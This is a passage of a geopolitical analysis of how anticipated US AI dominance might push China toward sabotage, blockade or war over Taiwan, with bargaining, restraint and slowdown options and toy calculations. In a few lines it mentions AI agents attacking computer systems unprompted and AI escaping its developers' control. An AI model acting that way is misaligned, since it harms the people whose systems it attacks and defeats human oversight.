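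Espionage works faster. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, which could close the current gap in models almost at once, though not the gap in compute. Smuggling has already raised China's compute by about half, by the estimate given earlier. American prosecutors catch some smugglers. In December 2025 they announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each, a tiny fraction of the estimated total.

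Beijing can bargain for chips as well. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to suspend some of their restrictions on each other for a year, and in December Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. A million H200s would add about a sixth to the 6 million H100-equivalents assumed for China in the earlier example. As long as Nvidia's supply is limited, some of those chips would otherwise go to American buyers. But Beijing can't count on such deals, because Washington can stop the sales at any time, and each time Beijing threatens to withhold rare earths, it encourages other countries to open their own mines.

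### A blockade or quarantine

A quarantine, in which Chinese ships stop and inspect some of the traffic to Taiwan, would show resolve with smaller losses than an invasion, but it would do little to American AI unless it also stopped air freight. A full blockade could eventually shut down the chip factories, but it would cost about $5 trillion, or 5 percent of world output, according to an estimate from Bloomberg's economists quoted in MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024). They estimated that a war would cost twice as much.

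In *Lights Out?* (2025), CSIS describes 26 war games of a blockade of Taiwan. Electricity was the island's weakest point, and the fighting was hard to contain once ships began to escort convoys. USIP's *Costly Conflict* warns that even a limited attack could escalate.

China's economic position makes a limited operation awkward. In the study by Greitens and colleagues, Logan Wright and Charlie Vest point out that Beijing would have to convince Washington that it was ready to escalate while convincing foreign companies that business would soon return to normal. Weak demand at home leaves China dependent on exports for growth. Wright and Vest expect economic losses to be fairly small at first, then rise sharply once markets believe war is likely. The longer Taiwan and its friends held out, the more pressure Beijing would face to either back down or start the large war it had hoped to avoid.

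### Waiting

At first, waiting has no downside and leaves every other option open. But it does not slow American AI, and if the shift in power turned out to be large and sudden, Beijing could lose its chance to fight under favorable conditions. It can reduce that risk through espionage and its own AI research while it waits, which is close to what it does now.

| Option | Effect on the American lead | Main risk to Beijing |
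| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic development | Narrows it over years | Comes too late |
| Espionage | Could remove the gap in models for some months | Tighter security and sanctions |
| Chip smuggling | Adds perhaps half to China's other compute | Arrests and stricter controls |
| Cyber sabotage | Days to months of delay per success | Retaliation, possibly military |
| Quarantine | Almost none | Loss of trade, escalation |
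| Full blockade | About eight months after a year, if it stops all chips | A major war |
| Bargaining over chips | Narrows the gap in compute slightly | Washington can reverse the deal |
| Waiting | None | Missing a sudden shift |

The delays for sabotage and a blockade are rough guesses, and the blockade figure comes from the earlier calculation for a total loss of Taiwan's chips. If they are about right, a blockade would delay the United States by little more than the seven months needed to make peace the better choice in the three-year example. Several successful acts of sabotage might cause the same delay with much less damage to China's economy, as long as Washington did not treat them as the start of a war.

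## Promises and limits that could remove the motive

If China would attack because it expects AI to make the United States much stronger, the United States could also try to prevent a war by offering to give up some of that future strength. It would lose part of its advantage, but it might lose more in a war.

### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states don't negotiate over power itself whenever a shift in it threatens to cause a war. In the usual models, two states divide a territory while their chances of winning a war change for reasons they don't control. Chadefaux lets them also divide the resources that determine those chances, such as warships or troops near a border. A rising state can't credibly promise to make only modest demands later, but it has no reason to demand more if it has given up the resources that would let it do so.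 In his basic model, states that can trade power never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise be.

A rising state that limits its rise can keep much of its gain. In the earlier example, where the American chance of victory rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in one year, attacking is better for China only if it expects that chance to exceed about 0.79. If the United States stopped at 0.78, its claim would be worth about 0.59 of everything in dispute, compared with 0.40 from an immediate war.

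States have made such bargains before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to limit their fleets, and the United States, whose navy was growing fast, scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. Germany could still grow richer, but France would get early warning if Germany began to rearm. Chadefaux thinks many such bargains leave no record, because a state may quietly forgo a military buildup that it expects to alarm its rivals. But such agreements don't always last. Japan left the naval treaty system at the end of 1936 and attacked the American fleet five years later.

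### What Washington could trade away

Compute resembles battleships more than any other part of AI does, because governments can count chips, agree on almost any number of them and ship them abroad. They can't do the same with knowledge, since nobody can unlearn a training method. Chadefaux replies that knowledge adds to power mostly in combination with material resources, so a state can offset an advantage in one by giving up some of the other. Suppose a country's strength in AI equals the square root of the product of its compute and the quality of its methods. A country with methods twice as good as its rival's would then be equally strong if it used half as much compute.

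A finished AI model is different, because the United States could give China a copy and keep the original. That would close the gap in models at once, and Washington could not take the copy back. But American companies would lose their most valuable secrets, and China would still have less compute to run the model on.

Chadefaux also describes when bargaining over power fails. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, arrive all at once. The rising state may then have to choose between giving up too little to reassure its rival and giving up so much that it has reason to fear the rival instead. AI that can do AI research entirely by itself could be such a capability.

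Limiting compute is also difficult because compute produces wealth as well as power, so the United States would lose a lot of economic growth. Chadefaux finds that war can occur in this situation if the two states value the future differently. The most dangerous pair is a patient declining state and an impatient rising one. He tentatively associates patience with autocracies and impatience with democracies, but warns that nobody can measure patience directly. The United States fits the impatient role fairly well, since its presidents serve four-year terms and its AI companies have investors to repay.

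A narrower limit would require governments to give up less. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example by requiring different hardware. Governments could then limit military systems without restricting commercial AI. But Beijing would have to believe that the United States could not quickly turn its civilian systems to military use.

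Concessions to one rival also weaken a state against others, and they can endanger the leaders who make them. In 1930 a gunman shot Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after his government signed a follow-up to the naval treaty. Many nationalists saw the signing as treason.

### Showing restraint

If the United States keeps its full lead, it could still try to show that it would not use that lead to threaten China's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do so even with a decisive strategic advantage.

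A government ties its hands when it arranges to be penalized for breaking a promise. The president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could require consultation before any first strike, so that breaking the pledge would damage the president's standing. In Patell and Guest's model, this works only if the penalty is larger than what an aggressive government would gain by breaking its promise. Ordinary political penalties look too small. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that dominated them.

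Sunk costs, which a government pays now whatever it does later, can sometimes reveal its intentions, but not here. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and exploiting its advantage would be worth 40 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 50, because it would also be buying the chance to exploit its advantage. An aggressive government would therefore make any payment that a restrained one would, so the payment could not reassure Beijing.

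Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. It could place many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it threatened a rival's survival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But the deposit would have to be enormous, and an aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force.

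The strongest measures would make an attack that threatened a rival's survival very difficult or impossible. Developers could build AI systems that refused to help with such an attack, or engineers could build weapons that disabled themselves outside an agreed area. An area limit is fairly simple, since the weapon only has to detect its location. Building AI that refuses is much harder, because developers cannot yet make refusals reliable. Beijing would also need to know that no secret data centre was training a different system, that the AI would not help build a successor without the same limits, and that American forces could not misuse the AI's ordinary scientific discoveries.

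Nearly all of these measures face two obstacles. First, the stakes grow with power. If AI made the American economy four times as large, a deposit worth 8 percent of today's output would be worth only 2 percent of the new total, while the gains from domination might be far greater. Second, intentions can change. Beijing might correctly judge that the present US government is restrained and still worry about its successor, or about how overwhelming power would change the same leaders.

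Patell and Guest accept that fully reassuring Beijing would be very hard if it were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But Beijing may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that Washington would exploit it. If Beijing thinks each of these is 90 percent likely, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of the outcome it fears is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. That is just above the 72 percent that made an attack rational in the earlier one-year example. If restraint lowers only the last estimate from 90 to 80 percent, the chance falls to 65 percent and China does better to wait.

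This result depends on the terms Beijing gets in the meantime. If it receives only half of what is in dispute, the threshold is about 48 percent, and restraint would have to bring the last estimate below 60 percent. But Patell and Guest point out that if Beijing expects to catch up, it only has to trust Washington's reassurance until then.

This kind of restraint targets fears for the survival of the Chinese state, so it could weaken the denial motive. It does much less to weaken the seizure motive, because the United States could keep every promise not to threaten China's survival and still use better drones to sink an invasion fleet.

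### Denial, punishment and reassurance

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the ways to avert attacks on AI development into three strategies. A state can protect its AI so that an attack would probably fail (denial), threaten to retaliate (punishment), or make peace more attractive to the attacker (reassurance).

A simple version of the denial motive shows what each strategy changes. An attack is worthwhile for Beijing if

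chance that it works × loss it would prevent > cost of attacking.

Suppose an attack on Taiwan would cost China 0.3 and could prevent a loss of 0.4. The attack is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75 percent. Denial lowers that chance. Punishment raises the cost, and if the cost exceeds 0.4, even an attack that is certain to succeed is not worthwhile. Reassurance lowers the loss that Beijing expects from American AI. Modest efforts can add up, because the expected benefit of attacking is the chance of success multiplied by the loss prevented. If the chance is 80 percent and the loss is 0.35, the expected benefit is 0.28, which is less than the cost of 0.3.

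Mueller thinks the main challenge for punishment is making the threat credible, since retaliation often harms the state that carries it out. He adds that a state might sabotage its rival's AI secretly and expect to escape retaliation, but China could not hide an invasion or blockade of Taiwan.

The strategies can also conflict. Mueller notes that a country cannot make its AI as safe as possible from attack and also leave it vulnerable to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but makes the rival more capable. He favours measures that do little harm to the other strategies, such as better tools for identifying who carried out a cyberattack. He also advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. This could reduce the shift in power Beijing expects, with almost no drawbacks, but AI companies have strong reasons to impress investors with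 bold claims about AGI.

Frelinger and Mueller build their strategy mainly on denial. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They take the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and they do not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

For Taiwan, resilience would include a reserve of chips. In the earlier wartime example, American companies had 8 million H100-equivalents waiting to be installed, and a year without Taiwan's output set them back eight months. With 16 million waiting, the setback would be a little over six months. The reserve would be expensive, because stored chips earn nothing and newer ones soon surpass them. It also wouldn't change the motive to seize the island, since China's odds of taking it would be the same.

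In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He concedes that trust is too low for promises to be enough on their own. A Chinese government would also have the strongest reason to break its pledge if it feared for its survival, which is when the pledge would matter most.

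### Slowing the pace of American AI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he opposes a pause. His main reasons were the accelerating use of AI to build AI and recent incidents in which AI agents attacked computer systems without being told to. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating among democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

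As in the earlier examples, a pause in AI development only postpones China's reason to attack, while a speed limit can remove it. A pause could also make the later shift of power more sudden if companies kept collecting chips during it.

A slower pace could help even if both countries slowed equally and the American lead stayed the same in months, because each month would mean a smaller gap in ability. If the United States took an extra six months and China did not slow down, the current lead of seven to nine months would shrink to one to three months. It might shrink less, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American advances to copy.

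Leavy (2026) objects in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a slowdown would help China. Chadefaux's solution requires some concession of this kind, but the concession could be too large. If China moved well ahead, the United States would become the declining state and might have its own motive for preventive war. China might also use better AI to improve its odds in the Taiwan Strait.

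Beijing would have trouble telling whether a slowdown was real. If American companies released fewer models but continued their research, their lead could grow while it appeared to shrink. Evaluators inside the companies could help verify a slowdown, but Beijing would have little reason to trust American evaluators whose full findings it could not see.

Amodei wants to keep the American lead. In his September essay, he also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Speed limits weaken the preventive motive by slowing the shift in power, but tighter export controls could strengthen it by making the shift larger and longer-lasting. Bauschard (2026),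 in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Bauschard thinks Amodei wants.

### Selling more chips and sharing the benefits

Chip sales could shrink the expected shift without slowing American companies much, but they would have to be large. In the earlier example, China has 6 million H100-equivalents and American companies have 34 million. If the two countries have equally good researchers, China's research output in Cotra's simple model is 42 percent of the American level (√(6/34)). Selling China a million H200s would raise it to 45 percent, and selling it 6 million H100-equivalents instead would raise it to 59 percent.

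Chips already in China are a more credible concession than a promise of future sales, because Washington cannot easily take them back. Sales of Taiwanese-made chips would also give Beijing more to lose from a war that stopped production. But if the chips raised China's odds by the same amount in a war today as in a later one, they would not reduce the expected shift in power.

Amodei has argued against such sales for a different reason. In January 2026, he wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He saw no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" during that time. If he is right about the timing, chip sales would affect the balance of power most in those same years. This would make them more useful for reassuring Beijing,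 but also more dangerous if Beijing means to attack anyway.

Washington could share the benefits of AI instead of the means to build it, for example by giving China access to new medicines or AI services. This would give China more to gain from peace, at less risk to the United States than sharing the means. Mueller thinks such rewards work best if they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Yet the United States could withdraw them once it was stronger, and a government that fears for its survival would worry little about losing access to a medicine.

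### Talks with China and assurances about Taiwan

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel, according to Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account of the talks, cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). But both leaders had rejected recent calls for a slowdown, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

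The talks therefore concern dangers that both countries share, not the balance of power. A hotline could still be useful if a runaway American AI agent broke into Chinese networks and Beijing mistook it for a deliberate attack. Patell and Guest consider diplomatic assurances weak evidence, because a government gives up nothing by making them. They think regular meetings can help with the problem of changing intentions by giving each government repeated chances to notice shifts in the other's aims. Meetings can also be used to negotiate commitments that do require a government to give something up.

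Assurances about Taiwan would affect Beijing's decision more directly. If Washington credibly promised not to support formal independence or station combat forces on the island, Beijing would have less reason to fear peace after the shift in power. China could check part of this promise far more easily than a limit on AI, because satellites can photograph bases and missile batteries. However, a later president could abandon the promise, and reassuring Beijing could alarm Taipei and Tokyo. The promise might also make Beijing think that Washington would not fight for Taiwan.

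Under the seizure motive, China stands to lose the ability to take Taiwan by force, and no such promise would preserve it. An American government could hardly promise to keep the island vulnerable to invasion. The most it could offer is to leave room for a peaceful settlement that the Taiwanese might accept, which would give Beijing a reason to wait.

Washington can also control the timing of arms sales. If it announces weapons years before they arrive, China learns that its odds will get worse and has time to attack before they do. Faster delivery after an announcement would shorten that window. The White House has been holding up the $14 billion package, which lengthens the window if Beijing expects Taiwan to receive the weapons eventually.

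## What Beijing would have to believe

A single war might both slow American AI and capture Taiwan, so an attack could make sense to Beijing even if neither goal would justify it alone. The decision would depend on several beliefs that multiply together, and a rough calculation can help show which matter most.

### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this calculation are invented. Gains and losses are shares of what Chinese leaders have at stake, and the status quo counts as zero.

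Let q be the chance that the United States makes an AI breakthrough that harms China, and L the loss this would cause. If China doesn't attack, it expects to lose q·L on average. If it does attack, it pays the cost of war, C. The war prevents the breakthrough with probability e, which reduces the expected loss to q·(1−e)·L. China also has a chance w of taking Taiwan and then a chance h of keeping it, and keeping it is worth V. So attacking beats a status quo that is secure apart from AI if

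q·e·L + w·h·V > C.

The denial motive is q·e·L and the seizure motive is w·h·V. Suppose w and h are both 0.5, V is 0.3 and C is 0.2.

| | Calm view | Alarmed view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a harmful US breakthrough (q) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that war prevents it (e) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Loss avoided (L) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gain from denial (q·e·L) | 0.036 | 0.315 |
| Gain from seizure (w·h·V) | 0.075 | 0.075 |
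| Total gain | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Cost of war (C) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better choice | Don't attack | Attack |

Without any fear of AI, China would gain 0.075 and lose 0.2 by attacking, which is consistent with its not having attacked. V would have to be above 0.8 for Taiwan alone to justify the war. So on these numbers, losing the ability to invade would hurt Beijing mainly by weakening its leverage over Taipei and Washington, and L includes that lost leverage.

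Beijing would have to be alarmed about at least two of q, e and L. Raising only one of them from its calm value to its alarmed value leaves the total gain below 0.17. Raising any two is enough, but the margin is small unless the two are q and e.

The expected losses from war, C, can also reverse the result. On the alarmed view, attacking is the worse choice if C is above 0.39, and published estimates of the damage are easily compatible with a value that high. If C is 0.2 for a conventional war and 0.95 for a nuclear one, a chance of nuclear war just above 25 percent raises the expected value above 0.39.

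The most doubtful number in the alarmed column is probably e, because cutting off Taiwan's chips is more likely to delay American AI than to stop it. With δ = 0.95, postponing a permanent loss by two years saves only 1 − 0.95², or about a tenth of it. Even if Beijing were certain the breakthrough was coming, the total gain would be about 0.16, still less than the cost. If the chance of a breakthrough were 50 percent, the delay would have to last more than six years for the gain to exceed the cost. So e can be anywhere near 0.7 only if Beijing believes it would use the delay to catch up for good.

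### Four beliefs behind the fear of a breakthrough

Beijing's estimate of q, the chance of a harmful breakthrough, depends on four beliefs: that AGI will arrive soon, that the United States will get it first, that it will give the United States a decisive advantage, and that Washington will use that advantage against China. Each percentage in the table assumes that the beliefs above it are true.

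| Belief | Calm view | Alarmed view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI arrives within several years | 70% | 90% |
| The United States gets it first | 80% | 90% |
| It brings a decisive advantage | 50% | 70% |
| Washington uses it against China | 70% | 90% |
| All four (q) | 20% | 51% |

A smaller American advantage would also harm China. A fuller calculation would include it separately, with a higher probability and a much lower L.

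Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes two of these beliefs. It argues that AI has no finish line, because AGI would keep changing and competitors would copy it, just as the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years. It also puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14, despite tighter export controls. CAISI found a gap of eight months in April, but a leader in Beijing who accepted the lower figure would have little reason to think the United States could stay ahead for long.

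Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration national security official, questions whether AGI would make a state more powerful in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security. The state would still have to apply AGI to particular tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means, which Stokes thinks could sometimes prove unworkable. Weisiger makes a similar point about war, where enemies adapt and first-mover advantages are easy to overstate. He expects policymakers who accept this to see much less reason for secrecy and racing.

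But people often adopt these beliefs together. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy circles adopted three ideas after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate. If the same happened in Beijing, q could rise quickly. If confidence in each of the four beliefs rose from 67 to 84 percent, q would rise from 20 to 50 percent.

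There is some evidence that such beliefs change what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Their advice also depended heavily on how long they thought they had to act, which varied with how they defined AGI. Advice in an exercise has no consequences, so real leaders would probably be more cautious.

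### Waiting a year for better evidence

Beijing could also wait and see. On the alarmed view, attacking now has a net gain of 0.39 − 0.20 = 0.19. Suppose that in a year Beijing would know for certain whether the breakthrough was coming. Half the time it would learn that it wasn't, and would avoid a war that would cost 0.2 and bring an expected 0.075 from taking Taiwan. Avoiding that war saves 0.125, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.125, or about 0.06.

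But American AI would get closer to the breakthrough during that year, so an attack would be less likely to stop it. Waiting is still better if e, which starts at 0.7, stays at or above 0.56.

Real evidence would be less reliable. If it were right only 80 percent of the time, reassuring evidence would reduce q from 50 to 20 percent. With e at 0.7 and L at 0.9, a 20 percent chance is still just enough to justify war, so Beijing would attack whatever it learned and would gain nothing by waiting. If the evidence were right 90 percent of the time, waiting would be better as long as e stayed above about 0.62.

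Waiting is more attractive if war would do China more harm. If C is 0.35 instead of 0.2, waiting is better unless e falls below about 0.49, and evidence that is right 80 percent of the time could change Beijing's decision.

How fast e would fall depends on how close AGI is. If AGI is five years away, a year of waiting might change e very little, but if AI is about to take over most AI research, a year could be all the time Beijing has. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and closeness of the danger are unclear.

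### RAND's study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash have made the most direct study of whether AGI could lead to preventive war. RAND later published it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They consider four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes in full:

- the kind of power shift that leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
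- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger

These four factors closely match the calculation above. The expected shift determines L and most of q, the effectiveness of an attack is e, and its cost is C. The inevitability of conflict corresponds to the belief about American intentions. None of the four covers the separate gain from taking Taiwan, so the framework describes the denial motive better than the seizure motive.

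Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever reaches AGI first. Leaders would also have to believe that force would work and that they could avoid a general war. Burdette and Demelash judge war unlikely based on theory and three scenarios, since there have been no wars over AGI to study.

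The calculation also helps explain their finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI might use it to find targets or defend itself, which would reduce its losses from an attack. Suppose the United States has AGI and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China will soon have it too. If a strike has a 50 percent chance of preventing this, and losing the monopoly would leave the United States worse off by 0.5, the strike's expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. That doesn't justify a strike if the United States expects to lose 0.2 by attacking, but it does if AGI reduces that loss to 0.1.

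This could make an American breakthrough look worse to Beijing. China might have to accept American terms, and its AI projects might come under attack. A Chinese leader who expected that would have a higher L and more reason to act before the United States had AGI.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in the study's findings. Telling leaders how powerful AI might become seems responsible, but it may make those who are convinced more willing to use force. He thinks the risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind would feel it still had time to catch up.

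### An American strike on Chinese AI

The United States could have a preventive motive of its own if China seemed about to build AGI first. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) describes Stokes's proposals as preparation for a potential Chinese breakthrough. He recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop one, and that it prepare to copy or steal the technology if China succeeds.

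*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) includes sabotage among the options, either by agents on the ground or by cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Another option is bombing Chinese data centres, which Stokes calls the most dangerous choice and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

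Washington would have no Taiwan to gain from such a strike, so the condition is simply

q·e·L > C,

where q is now the chance of a harmful Chinese breakthrough. With the alarmed values of e and L and a cost of 0.2, q would have to be above 32 percent. That is hard to believe while American models are months ahead, so the case for a strike depends on China surprising everyone. The cost would probably be well above 0.2 as well, because China would have strong reason to retaliate for bombs on its own territory.

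Stokes's proposals could still affect how Beijing sees American intentions. The nationalist Chinese news site Guancha, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), attacked the report for using an imagined technology as an excuse to hit civilian infrastructure and for pushing a technological rivalry towards open war. A news site's anger is weak evidence of what Xi thinks, and a think tank doesn't make American policy. But suppose reports like this one led Beijing to put the chance that Washington would exploit an advantage at 90 percent instead of 70. On the calm view, q would rise only from 20 to 25 percent, far too little to justify an attack on Taiwan.

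### Why some people rate the danger higher

Katzke and Futerman expect a race to superintelligence to be much more dangerous than the RAND study's low probability of war suggests. They start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would be decisive, which is close to the alarmed view. This assumption makes L very large, and q high for whichever country is losing the race.

They also worry that AI could escape its developers' control. A runaway American AI could harm China even if Washington had no hostile intentions, so Beijing's belief about American intent would matter less, and promises of American restraint would be less reassuring.

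Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about cooperation, though. They call the race a trust dilemma. Unlike in Root's prisoner's dilemma, each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Suppose each country gets 4 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3, because its AI might escape control, and the other gets 0. A country then does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

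Trust can therefore prevent a race in this model. But if Beijing is convinced that the United States will race, it gains nothing by holding back and has to choose between racing and interfering with American AI.

Most of the disagreement with the RAND study is about whether leaders hold the necessary beliefs. Burdette and Demelash accept that a leader might go to war if he both expected AGI to leave his country at the mercy of enemies committed to its destruction and thought he could prevent this without a general war. Katzke and Futerman show what follows if leaders accept the racers' assumptions. Neither argument shows what Beijing's leaders believe.

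### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of AGI have become much shorter. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on November 10 by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that all its contributors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the earliest forecast among them gave only even odds of this before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

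Not everyone agrees with these forecasts. In 2025 Kreps assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away. The AI Futures Project also relies heavily on its estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. Still, the forecasters who follow AI most closely have recently moved in the same direction.

Shorter AGI forecasts could raise or lower the chance of an attack on Taiwan, because they make a breakthrough look more likely but leave an attack less time to work. By the earlier estimates, cutting off Taiwan's chips would be most effective if AGI were roughly two to six years away.

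Suppose an attack would have a 70 percent chance of preventing the breakthrough in that case and a 10 percent chance otherwise. The table compares a short-timeline forecast, loosely modelled on the AI Futures Project's, with a longer-timeline one.

| When AGI arrives | Chance that an attack now prevents it | Short forecast | Longer forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within about a year | 10% | 50% | 10% |
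| In two to six years | 70% | 35% | 60% |
| Later or never | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Average chance of preventing it | | 31% | 46% |

With the alarmed values for everything else, attacking gains China about 0.21 under the short forecast and 0.28 under the longer one. Both gains exceed the 0.2 that China would lose by attacking, but the first only barely does. A Chinese leader who fully believed the most dramatic American forecasts might conclude that it was already too late to stop AGI by attacking Taiwan.

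*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong post on China's invasion barges, argues that a war could come before either government takes AGI very seriously. That now looks doubtful for the United States, since Transformer reports that senior American officials were already concerned about AGI during the Biden administration. It has also become less likely that war would come first, because AI forecasts have moved to 2027 and 2028, while US intelligence agencies judged in March that China did not then plan to invade in 2027.

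The argument is still plausible for China, but Beijing could also go to war over a Taiwanese election or a collision at sea, without considering AGI. Such a war would disrupt the chip supply just as much, so it could also change who gets AGI first.

### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

Stokes considers four interpretations of whether China is pursuing AGI and concludes that a messy mixture of all four describes the situation best. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities, but CNAS finds that it isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. If that is right, Chinese leaders probably hold neither the calm view nor the alarmed one with much conviction, because they think about AI mainly in other terms.

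Official statements also suggest that Beijing sees AI mainly as a practical technology. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean artificial general intelligence, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so it is weak evidence that the Politburo expected machines to match people at most tasks. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi stressed self-reliance in chips and software and putting AI to practical use. In its plan to spread AI through more than 90 percent of the economy by 2030, the government also treats AI as a technology for factories and services.

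Some Chinese technology executives talk much more like American ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was certain and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Chinese leaders hear from these executives. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. That suggests Beijing sees their knowledge as a strategic asset, though governments also protect knowledge of jet engines and batteries.

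Beijing's actions are more informative, because acting on a mistaken belief would harm China. If Xi thought that AGI would decide the balance of power within two or three years, he should want every advanced chip he could get. Yet Beijing has at times discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington allowed them to have. Discouraging these purchases makes sense if the contest will last for decades and China needs its own chip industry, but it makes very little sense if the contest will be over by 2029.

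Xi also rejected calls to slow AI development in September. If he feared losing the race, he should have been interested in anything that would slow the United States, although he might have doubted that Washington would keep its word or that China could catch up under the same limits. His purge of the PLA's commanders suggests that he does not expect to fight soon.

In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, so he would probably need little persuading that Washington would exploit a decisive advantage. But Beijing does not seem convinced that AGI is near or that it would be decisive.

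As a rough guess, suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI will arrive within several years and a 70 percent chance that the United States would then get it first. Suppose it also thinks there is a 30 percent chance that this would bring a decisive advantage and a 90 percent chance that Washington would use it against China. Then q is about 9 percent. Even with an alarmed Beijing's values for e and L, China would gain less than 0.14 from attacking Taiwan and lose 0.2.

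These beliefs could change quickly. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie in 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

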